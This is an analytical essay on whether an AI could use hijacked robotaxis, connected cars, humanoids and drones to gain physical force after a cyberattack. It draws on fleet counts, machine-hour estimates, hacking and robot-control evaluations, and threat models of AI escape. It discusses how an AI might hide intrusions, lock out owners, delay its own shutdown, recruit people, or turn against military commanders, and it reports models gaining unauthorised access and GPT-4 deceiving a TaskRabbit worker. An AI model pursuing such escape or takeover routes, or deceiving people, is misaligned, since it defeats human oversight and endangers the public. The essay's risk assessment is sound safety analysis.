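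These figures are rough because they assume that sales stay constant and that owners always scrap the oldest cars first. They also overstate the danger, because a car from 2005 usually has no modem and so can't be hijacked over the internet. The vulnerable cars are those built after modems became common but before the security rules applied. Some of them will lose their connection when phone companies switch off older networks, but others will stay online after their makers have stopped issuing updates.

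Robots and drones have a much smaller backlog of products sold before security rules applied. Most consumer models wear out within a few years, and makers have so far sold few humanoids. If sales grow as the makers hope, nearly all the humanoids working in Europe in 2035 will have gone on sale after the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements took effect.

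## What hijacked machines could do, and for how long

The number of vulnerable machines is a poor measure of what an attacker could do with them. A hijacked machine may be able to carry out a single harmful or obstructive act, such as hitting something or blocking a road. It is much harder to use one for sustained work, such as guarding a door, carrying supplies, repairing equipment or holding a place against people who want it back. Such work takes hours or days, and something usually goes wrong that somebody has to fix.

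Following up an attack with force usually takes sustained work, because someone or something must still hold whatever was gained when the power comes back. A single act is enough only if it destroys something the defender can't quickly replace, as at Natanz.

Most hijacked civilian machines could perform a single act at best, because their makers designed them for one job and left the rest to people. A factory cart can carry a load to the right door, but a person has to load and unload it.

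Obstruction is a partial exception, because a stalled car keeps blocking a traffic lane without fuel, an operator or a connection. It stays there until the defender clears it. If 1,000 cars stall and a city has 50 tow trucks that each need half an hour per car, clearing them takes 10 hours, or less if drivers can push some aside. That could seriously delay repair crews and police, but it would not provide anyone to do their work.

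### Trams, trains and stalled cars

In January 2008 a 14-year-old boy in Łódź, Poland, used an altered television remote control to move tram points, the sections of rail that send a tram onto one track or another. He told police it was a prank. One driver tried to turn right, but his tram went left, and its rear car jumped the rails and hit another tram. Four trams derailed, and twelve people were hurt.

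He steered the trams by moving the track points, without touching the trams' own controls. This gave him a high degree of control over where they went, but almost no control over what happened once they derailed. He also had to be in the city, and police said he had trespassed in tram depots to learn how the system worked.

The other Polish case involved more vehicles but did less harm. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone broadcast false emergency-stop signals over the railway's radio system near Szczecin, in the north-west, and about 20 trains halted. The system did not check who was sending, because it was meant to let any railway worker stop all nearby trains at once. Listeners also heard the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Trains were running again within hours, and nobody was hurt. More false stops followed elsewhere in Poland over the next few days, and police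 arrested two Polish men in Białystok, one of them a police officer.

Polish railways were carrying much of the West's military aid to Ukraine, so a long stoppage could have delayed deliveries. But stopping trains this way requires a transmitter within range and someone to keep using it, and every broadcast helps the police find it.

No one has stalled thousands of moving cars at once, so the evidence comes from a model. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated a multi-lane road just after hackers disable many of the cars on it. They found that percolation theory could predict whether moving cars can still get between the stopped ones. Physicists use the same theory to work out, for example, whether water can pass through porous rock.

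A simplified calculation shows that doubling the number of stalled cars can make a route almost certain to be blocked. Suppose a road has three lanes and every car-length of each lane has a 10% chance of holding a stalled car. The chance that three stalled cars stand side by side and close the road at a given point is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A route 1,000 car-lengths long, about 5 kilometres, has a 37% chance of being open from end to end. If the 10% rises to 20%, the chance of a closure at each point rises to eight in a thousand, and the route has about one chance in 3,000 of being open.

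Vivek and colleagues applied their model to Manhattan's streets. In their university's announcement of the work, they said that stalling 20% of the cars at rush hour would freeze traffic across the borough, and that stalling 10% would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

The doubtful assumption is that a hacker can stop a large share of the cars while they are moving. The server flaws that exposed millions of cars mainly affected locks and starting, and a car that won't start is nearly always parked, so it doesn't block a lane. Robotaxis are a greater concern because they have already stopped in the road in San Francisco and Wuhan.

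### How many machines there are, and who keeps them running

Waymo has about 4,000 robotaxis and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly aims to have 8,000 by the end of this year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), but it may well miss that target, since it would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks. Bloomberg estimated that, as of September, San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, while several of the 13 metropolitan areas had only dozens (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, "4 million rides a month?").

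These cars are concentrated in a few cities and work most of the day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 51,000 rides a day in California in September, or more than 20 per car. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so a hijacker would find many of them moving with nobody inside to notice anything wrong. But depot workers plug the cars in, and a fleet that stopped returning would run out of charge within a day or so.

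No official worldwide count of connected cars exists. Commercial estimates run to several hundred million, far more than any other type of machine covered here that can do serious damage. Their owners refuel them, and most are parked at any given moment.

America's FAA had about 800,000 drones on its register in 2025. The register leaves out the lightest drones if people fly them only for fun, and it includes some that their owners have lost or stopped using. Most consumer drones carry only a camera. DJI's FlyCart 30, a delivery drone, can lift 30 kilograms, but DJI says it can fly for only about 18 minutes with that load.

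Factory robots are much more numerous than humanoids. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, puts the total at 5 million in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China and about 38,500 in the United States. Factory robots run as long as they have mains power, and the largest can lift over two tonnes, but only within reach of where they stand.

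Mobile robots for transport and logistics could be more useful to an attacker. Companies sold 117,500 of them in 2025, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Some carry hundreds of kilograms and drive themselves to a charger. Most need flat floors and a map of the building, so an attacker couldn't use them to control a street. Companies also sold 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mainly household machines such as vacuum cleaners, according to the same release.

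Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. For 2025, the IFR reported about 7,000, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reported more than twice as many, and the market research firm IDC (2026) reported more than 18,000. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The IFR counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres and leaves out consumer and military models. Its figure therefore excludes Unitree's G1, the humanoid that Laflamme hijacked, which is about 130 centimetres tall.

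The figures for 2026 are harder to reconcile. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two worldwide counts for the first half of the year, 19,100 and 22,000, but also a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of another Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments in the same period above 40,000. Counterpoint's latest count is more than 38,000 worldwide for the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) ("Global humanoid shipments pass 16,000 in the third quarter"). Adding Counterpoint's 16,000 for 2025 gives about 54,000 humanoids in the world if few have broken down, or perhaps twice that if the higher Chinese counts are right.

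Few humanoid robots have jobs that would interest an attacker. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), 13% of shipments in the first half of the year went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Robots used for entertainment probably have no software for tasks such as moving crates.

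Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), told Reuters that many of the 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work and that research institutions had bought many of them (*Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Carmakers, among the first customers, had single- or double-digit numbers in their plants. The IFR's own release describes the 7,000 as meant for commercial use beyond research and entertainment, which is hard to reconcile with her remark about research institutions. The release also says that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

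The makers' specifications give a rough idea of what one machine of each kind can do.

| Machine | What it can carry | How long it runs | Who keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi (Jaguar I-Pace, a Waymo model) | Four passengers and luggage | About 230 miles per charge in the ordinary version | Depot staff |
| Ordinary petrol car | Four or five people | Usually 300 miles or more per tank | Owner and garage |
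| Consumer drone (DJI Air 3S) | Its own camera | Up to 45 minutes | Owner, who changes the battery |
| Factory arm | A few kilograms to over two tonnes | As long as it has mains power | Line workers and technicians |
| Small humanoid (Unitree G1) | 2 to 3 kilograms per arm | About 2 hours | Owner, who changes the battery |

Larger humanoids lift more but do not necessarily run much longer. The Chinese maker UBTech said that two to four hours was typical for a full-size model (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026), but it had a reason to call a short battery life normal, because it was defending a companion robot that critics thought should last the night. Five months later it launched an industrial model with a reported battery life of eight hours (TechNode, *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life*, 2026). The eight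 hours may not come from one charge, since the robot works eight-hour shifts on two batteries that can be changed in 30 seconds, according to Faisal's *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (2026).

Some humanoids no longer need a person to change their batteries. *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a factory humanoid that changes its own, and *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (Ubergizmo, 2026) reports that Samsung plans one too. This removes one of the clearest limits on endurance, at least inside a factory. The robot still needs charged batteries within walking distance and electricity to recharge them, which a cyberattack that blacks out the area would cut off. It may also still be unable to replace a worn joint or get up after a bad fall.

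### Counting usable machine-hours

Multiplying the main limits together gives a rough measure of how much work a hijacked fleet could do before people have to step in:

usable machine-hours = machines in the fleet × share reachable × share ready to move × endurance

"Reachable" means the hijacker can send the machine commands it will obey. "Ready to move" means the machine is charged, switched on and free to go somewhere, not in a box or hanging from a laboratory frame.

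The example uses 20,000 humanoids, the number that the Chinese company AgiBot had built by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The calculation assumes a hypothetical flaw, not a known one in AgiBot's robots. For drones, it uses the 800,000 on the American register. All the shares are assumptions, and the 50% for reachability is deliberately generous.

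| | Humanoids | Consumer drones |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in the fleet | 20,000 | 800,000 |
| Share reachable | 50% | 50% |
| Share ready to move | 20% | 0.5% |
| Endurance | 3 hours | 0.5 hours |
| **Usable machine-hours** | **6,000** | **1,000** |

The drone fleet is 40 times larger, but both fleets end up with 2,000 machines moving because nearly all the drones are unready to fly at any given time. A drone usually sits in a bag with its power off, and an owner who flies for 50 minutes a week has it in the air 0.5% of the time. If every reachable drone were charged and outdoors, the total would be 200,000 machine-hours instead of 1,000. A hacker can't make that happen over the internet, because somebody has to take each drone out of its bag. Some professional drones live in outdoor docks that charge and launch them, and a much larger share of a fleet like that would be ready to fly.

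For the humanoids, the total depends most on what share of them an attacker can reach. Raising the endurance from two hours to eight raises the total from 4,000 machine-hours to 16,000, and raising the share ready to move from 5% to 50% raises it from 1,500 to 15,000. But the share an attacker can reach could be almost anything. The published tests of software spreading between humanoids involved two robots at a time, which would provide six machine-hours if each ran for three hours. A flaw that worked on every robot would provide 12,000, and a single server flaw could extend an attacker's reach from two robots to all of them.

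A workforce of 1,000 people, about as many as a medium-sized hospital employs, does 8,000 hours of work in an eight-hour day. The humanoids' 6,000 hours equal a day's work by 750 people, and the drones' 1,000 hours equal a day's work by 125. Even these figures overstate what the machines could do, because people can climb stairs, open unfamiliar doors and notice when a plan has stopped making sense. People can also work again the next day, whereas most of these robots would still be where their batteries ran out.

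AgiBot's robots are also spread over many cities, and an attacker who wants to hold one building can't use a robot in another country. If 2% of the fleet were in the right city, the attacker would have 40 working humanoids and a total of 120 machine-hours, equal to one day's work by 15 people.

Robotaxis could provide more machine-hours in one city than humanoids, because so many of them share a city and they are nearly always ready. If 50% of San Francisco's 1,200 cars are reachable, 80% of those are ready to move and each has five hours of charge left, that gives 480 cars and 2,400 machine-hours, 20 times as many machine-hours as humanoids would provide in a similar city. But the cars could only drive. They couldn't load themselves or do anything else at their destination.

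These totals will grow, perhaps quickly. Reuters cites a Bank of America estimate of 90,000 humanoids shipped this year and 1.2 million by 2030, while IDC expects 510,000 in 2030. Bank of America's estimate for this year fits the highest Chinese count but is well above Counterpoint's projection of just over 50,000. If a million humanoids were eventually in use, with half of them reachable and half of those ready, running each ready machine for eight hours would provide 2 million machine-hours, as many hours as 250,000 people work in a day. That half of them share a flaw would then be an even bigger assumption, because several makers would probably divide the market.

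The jobs humanoids do matter as much as their numbers. Counterpoint forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. Manufacturing and warehousing took 18% in the first half of 2026, and the increase may not happen on time. If it does, many more robots will be skilled and strong enough to carry and handle things.

### What 117 drones needed in June 2025

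Machine-hours are a poor measure of how much damage a single attack can do. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 small drones. Even if each flew for half an hour, which is probably too long, their combined flight time was less than 60 hours. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought about 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Even by the American estimate, the loss was serious, because the aircraft hit included bombers that Russia no longer builds.

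Most of the work came before the flights. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare and each drone had its own pilot. Ukraine's security service smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins with roofs that opened by remote control. Lorry drivers, who apparently didn't know what was inside, then took the cabins to places a short flight from the airfields. People also chose which aircraft to hit, fitted the explosives and made sure every drone was fully charged on the day.

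Someone who hijacked 117 consumer drones would find them wherever their owners were flying them, with partly used batteries and no explosives. The hijacker could crash them into things or frighten a crowd, and even one drone at an airport can stop flights for a while. To get an effect like Ukraine's, the hijacker would need people to collect the drones, arm them and move them close to their targets, and those people could buy drones in a shop instead.

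## Could hijacked machines supply an AI with the force it lacks?

An AI that can carry out a major cyberattack may lack the physical force that Gartzke thought an attacker needs to follow it up. The argument that it could use other people's machines instead rests on five premises:

1. The AI could break into many machines at about the same time.
2. Its access would let it steer or task them, not just stop them.
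3. It could operate bodies it had never controlled before.
4. The machines could do the work that the cyber window calls for.
5. Its control would last until the work was done, despite the owners' efforts to end it.

The argument fails if any of these five premises is false. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%. The combined chance could be well above that because the premises are not independent. A more capable AI would probably be better at hacking, controlling robots and keeping the owners out. Even so, strong evidence for only one premise is not enough to establish the argument.

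### Breaking into many machines at once

AI hacking ability improved quickly in 2026. In April the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed.

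GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in earlier tests. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI defines this partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

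However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network, so the models did not have to evade anyone, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. But Claude models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, in four incidents that Anthropic has assessed.

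The usual objection to this premise is that machines and their makers vary widely. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network, so the test did not cover cars or robots. The test is still relevant because a fleet server is often on a company network of this kind. But an intruder who reached the server would have to learn how that company's machines take commands, and start again with the next company.

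Two other tests came closer to physical equipment. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The difficulty ratings seem rough, since GPT-6 Astra did worse on the medium challenges than on the hard ones. Earlier in the year a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

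Variety is also a weaker defence against an AI than against a human team, because an AI can run many copies of itself. If breaking into a maker's network cost 100 times as much as Zero Energy did, attacking 50 makers would cost only $840,000. AI tools have already found flaws in several unrelated robots within hours. Some of the variety is also disappearing. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a single interface that let ten language models control drones, including one physical aircraft, without code written for a particular model or type of flight software. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, reports that Anthropic has released a preview of a common standard for connecting AI to laboratory and factory equipment. These projects have legitimate uses, but they would also leave an intruder with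 less to learn about each machine.

Avoiding detection seems to be a bigger obstacle than variety. Unlike a thief who copies a company's files and leaves, an AI that wanted to take over many fleets at once would have to keep its access to each one hidden until it was ready. If each break-in had a 90% chance of staying hidden that long, the chance that all 20 out of 20 did would be 12%. The AI might go ahead with the fleets it could still access, but one discovery could lead the other makers to search their own systems. Defenders can use the same AI models, and makers have the advantage of knowing their own software.

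An AI could already plausibly break into one or two large fleets. The public tests provide very little evidence about whether it could break into dozens while security teams were looking for it.

### Getting more than a stop command

An AI that broke into a carmaker's server could send false commands faster than a person could, but it would still rarely find a command there that steers the car.

An AI could write new driving software for hijacked cars if it found a way around code signing. Hardware may soon be a bigger obstacle than programming skill, because new software cannot give an old car a camera or a steering motor. Cars with lane keeping already have both, so the number of cars an AI could in principle drive is growing as driver aids spread. Nobody has demonstrated converting a car this way over a network.

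Robots and robotaxis fit the premise much better because they already contain software for moving around. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves. They could complete some real navigation and handling tasks by supervising software already trained to move the robot. The researchers conclude that tests of a model on its own will understate what it can do with access to such software.

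So the premise is true of many robots and, as far as destinations go, of robotaxis, but not of most of the hundreds of millions of connected cars that make the total sound so alarming.

### Operating an unfamiliar body

The most direct test of this premise is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), which used the Unitree Go2, the small robot dog in which Laflamme later found flaws. Anthropic randomly divided eight employees with little experience of robots into two teams, gave only one team access to Claude, and had both try to make Go2s fetch beach balls. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

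Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some false information it found online, dismissed the easiest way to connect and eventually needed a hint. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. With only two teams and one day of testing, some of the difference may have been luck.

Before the experiment, the organisers had tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, and it got stuck at the connection stage. Less than a year later, in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the work to the newer Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. It got past the connection stage and took under 10 minutes to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. Those tasks had taken 181 minutes for the team that used Claude and 361 for the other.

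A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot and approved Claude's commands, so this was not a hijacking. The Go2 is also popular, with plenty of information about it online, so the result may not apply to a rare machine. Claude got the robot into position behind the ball but controlled the push too badly to fetch it.

*Claude plays robotics* then tested several models on other bodies. Balancing a legged robot by setting its motors directly would take about 83 corrections a second, but the models needed 2.5 to 5 seconds for each one. Even with the simulation paused to give them time, no model could get a Unitree G1 humanoid up from the floor. Models did better with a robot dog whose own software handled the walking, but they still got lost in the real world. Every model that tried to take a Go2 robot dog once around the office corridors failed. In another test, a model saw its target reflected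 in a glass door and headed for the door until someone stopped the robot.

Newer models have done much better with robot arms. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, had nine models control a real two-armed robot in six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting objects in a safe. A model could make up to 40 moves per attempt and received partial credit for each stage it completed. The best models had average scores of 45% to 48%, mostly from tasks they had partly completed when they ran out of moves. Leet and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups. In that study, the model could write its own control programs, and the work was slow and expensive.

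The best average score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. At 48%, it can double only once more on this test. But the rate suggests that any claim about what models cannot do with a robot arm may be out of date within months.

Success also depends heavily on the robot and set-up. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models in simulation, and all four scored zero at stacking bowls because they could not grip the rims. On Leet and colleagues' real robot, the same four models stacked bowls in at least 70% of attempts. A model that can do a job with one gripper may therefore fail at it with another, which is a serious problem for an AI that takes over whatever robots it can reach.

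Huang and colleagues found that the four models were very good at understanding instructions but scored only 39% to 47% on general handling tasks. Software trained specifically for robots scored 63% to 66%. An AI could use such software if the robot already had it or had the computing power to run it.

Drones are easier to operate, since they usually stabilise themselves and don't need to grip anything. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could fly a drone to a named object. In simulation, the best model succeeded in 64% of attempts. Large models often lost moving targets because they took too long to choose each action. When one model flew four drones itself, the best result was success in about half of the tasks. This rose to 93% when the model only gave orders and a faster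 model flew each drone. The paper's tests with real drones had broadly similar results.

So a capable AI could probably move many unfamiliar robots around and do some simple handling with them. In most of these tests, though, people had mounted the cameras, described the controls to the model and put everything within reach. *Project Fetch* suggests that models can do part of that preparation, but nobody has published a test in which a model did all of it on a robot it had broken into.

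### Doing the work

Follow-on force usually requires long tasks, and errors add up over many steps. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct mistakes, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. The stronger models in Leet and colleagues' tests could often recover from mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect of small errors. It applies to errors the models could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

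Robots also damage themselves. Leet and colleagues report that another team stopped its tests on real arms after 33 recorded trials because GPT-6 Astra kept ordering unsafe movements that broke the hardware. In Leet and colleagues' own tests, one model took so long between moves that an arm sometimes overheated while holding its position. A laboratory can repair an arm and try again, but a hijacker would need a person or another capable robot to make the repair.

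Sceptics therefore regard upkeep as the weakest point in the argument. An attacker with enough robots could replace each one that failed, but only if the spares were nearby and charged. Few cities have enough humanoids for that today, based on the previous section's estimates of machine-hours.

Direct control is also expensive. GPT-6 Astra, the fastest model in Leet and colleagues' tests, completed 54 stages an hour at $4.51 each, or about $245 an hour for one robot. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $5 an hour but took four times as long per stage. These prices are falling quickly. An AI that had stolen computing power would not pay them, but it would still need enough computers to control all the robots at once.

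However, an AI might need less physical work done than an invading army would, because an army has to hold territory, whereas an AI may only need to delay its shutdown. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American authorities could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI fast enough, because they might not know where it was running, a court order could take time, and data centres have backup power. Such delays would reduce the force an AI needs, but they also weaken the case that it would need robots at all, because they do not depend on machines guarding it.

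### Keeping control

Companies have often fixed known flaws within days, but an AI might not need the machines for longer than that, since it would only have to control them until the work was done.

An AI could lock owners out of their machines, as one flaw in the Vision 60 robot dog allows. It could also react to each countermeasure in seconds and on many machines at once, while a company's engineers were still working out what had happened.

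People near the machines may be a better safeguard than the company's engineers. If 1,000 humanoids stand in 1,000 laboratories, each has someone nearby who can remove its battery, and these people can all act at once, so the attacker gains no advantage from numbers. Robotaxis are different because a small staff looks after thousands of cars spread across a city. A warehouse that runs at night with almost nobody inside would be more like a robotaxi fleet than a laboratory.

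A hijacker is thus most likely to keep control of machines that work far from people. These are becoming more common, because companies buy robots partly to employ fewer workers. For now, most humanoids depend on people every day, which also gives those people many chances to notice that something is wrong.

### Losing the network and the power

Even if each of the five premises held on its own, the cyberattack could still undermine the hijacking. An AI that brought down a city's mobile network and electricity would cut itself off from many of its machines, and the rest could not recharge. The attack would also stop owners from sending software fixes over the network, but unlike the AI, they could still reach the machines in person.

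The AI's own computers might well keep running through a power cut. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which data centres ran on backup power after losing their grid connection. But a humanoid or delivery robot has only its battery, and the mobile masts that connect it usually have backup power for no more than a few hours.

The AI could try to avoid this by leaving some networks and power stations running. But it would then have less disruption to exploit, and the police, repair crews and machine owners could use the same networks. The authorities could also switch off the mobile service if they decided the hijacked machines were the greater danger.

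Machines with enough onboard autonomy don't need a link. Military developers are working towards such autonomy because radio links fail in war. In Collins (2026), *Future of battlefield AI must be built for disconnection*, Andreas Hellander says resilience comes from "designing for disconnection". His company, Scaleout, has a commercial interest in the idea, but drones in Ukraine that finish their approach on their own show that it already works for simple missions.

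The AI that flies a drone can also be quite small. Park and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) on examples of drone flight. It succeeded in only 31% of simulated tasks but outperformed the largest models in real flight, partly because it reacted faster. The team measured its speed on a data-centre graphics card, which a small drone could not carry. It would probably run more slowly on a lighter chip.

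Onboard autonomy therefore solves the problem of the link, but the AI would have to give the machines their orders in advance and could not correct them if the situation changed. Its own intelligence would contribute little once the link was gone, since each machine could use only the software on board. The AI would also have to install that software before the attack, when somebody might discover it. Even with autonomy, the machines would still run out of charge.

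The dependence problem matters least for short missions by machines that are already in place and charged. It nearly rules out work that lasts days, unless the machines have their own electricity supply.

### Measurements that would change the assessment

Several of the premises could become much stronger or weaker within a year or two. These results would show it:

| Premise | Would strengthen it | Would weaken it |
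|---|---|---|
| Breaking into many machines | A model completes tests that include an alert security team and several makers' fleet servers | Security teams catch most AI intruders before they reach a fleet server |
| Steering or tasking | A growing share of machines takes destinations or tasks from a server without a second check | A growing share checks movement commands on a separate computer that the server cannot reprogram |
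| Operating unfamiliar bodies | A model completes most tasks in real time on a robot it has not seen before, with nobody preparing the set-up | Scores keep falling sharply when the robot or its cameras change |
| Doing the work | Robots regularly work for a week without human help outside a prepared site | Robots still need a person every few hours |
| Keeping control | Owners take days to recover a fleet in realistic drills, or the machines can recharge during a blackout | Owners recover a fleet within minutes, even with the network down |

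Companies could collect most of these figures now, but few publish them. Robot makers know how often their machines need help, and robotaxi companies could measure how quickly they can stop a fleet that no longer responds to its server.

### People instead of machines

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs' lack of bodies would not protect people for long, because a large population of AIs could earn money, recruit human allies and find computers that their opponents could not easily switch off. Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, made a similar case in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected that AIs could direct human workers, and thought that factories could make far more robots once AI made robots useful.

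There is some evidence that AI can get people to do physical work. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, with people doing the physical jobs. In a test OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Researchers helped the model with parts of that test. People can also do physical work for someone whose purpose they don't know. The Moscow taxi drivers followed false orders, and the lorry drivers carrying Ukrainian drones apparently did not know what their cargo was.

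Criminal cases show that a stranger can recruit people remotely, even for serious crimes. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Russia's Wagner Group had recruited the organiser online. An AI with money could presumably approach people the same way, and they might never learn who was paying them. But the police caught the group, and a court jailed its members in 2025.

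People hired by an AI would avoid many of the problems that limit hijacked machines. They can open doors, charge and repair equipment, and keep working when the network goes down. But they can also change their minds, ask questions or call the police, and they become more likely to do so as the AI asks more of them. They would also be difficult to pay during a blackout. Still, for most physical tasks today, hiring a few people seems easier than hijacking and maintaining a group of robots. The limits of hijacked machines are therefore only somewhat reassuring to anyone worried about AI gaining physical power.

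Karnofsky and Shulman are also right that today's robot numbers are a poor guide to the long run. If millions of humanoids worked in warehouses, charged themselves and repaired one another, the objections about upkeep and custody would be much weaker. Sceptics can rightly reply that people will have years to add independent stop systems as the numbers grow, but buyers also want robots that work without supervision, and some safeguards add cost or interrupt the work.

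An AI might not need to hijack drones if an army had already put it in charge of them. It would then have working machines, trained maintenance crews and protected communications. If it turned against its commanders, the encryption designed to keep out strangers would not block its orders, because they would come from the army's own system.
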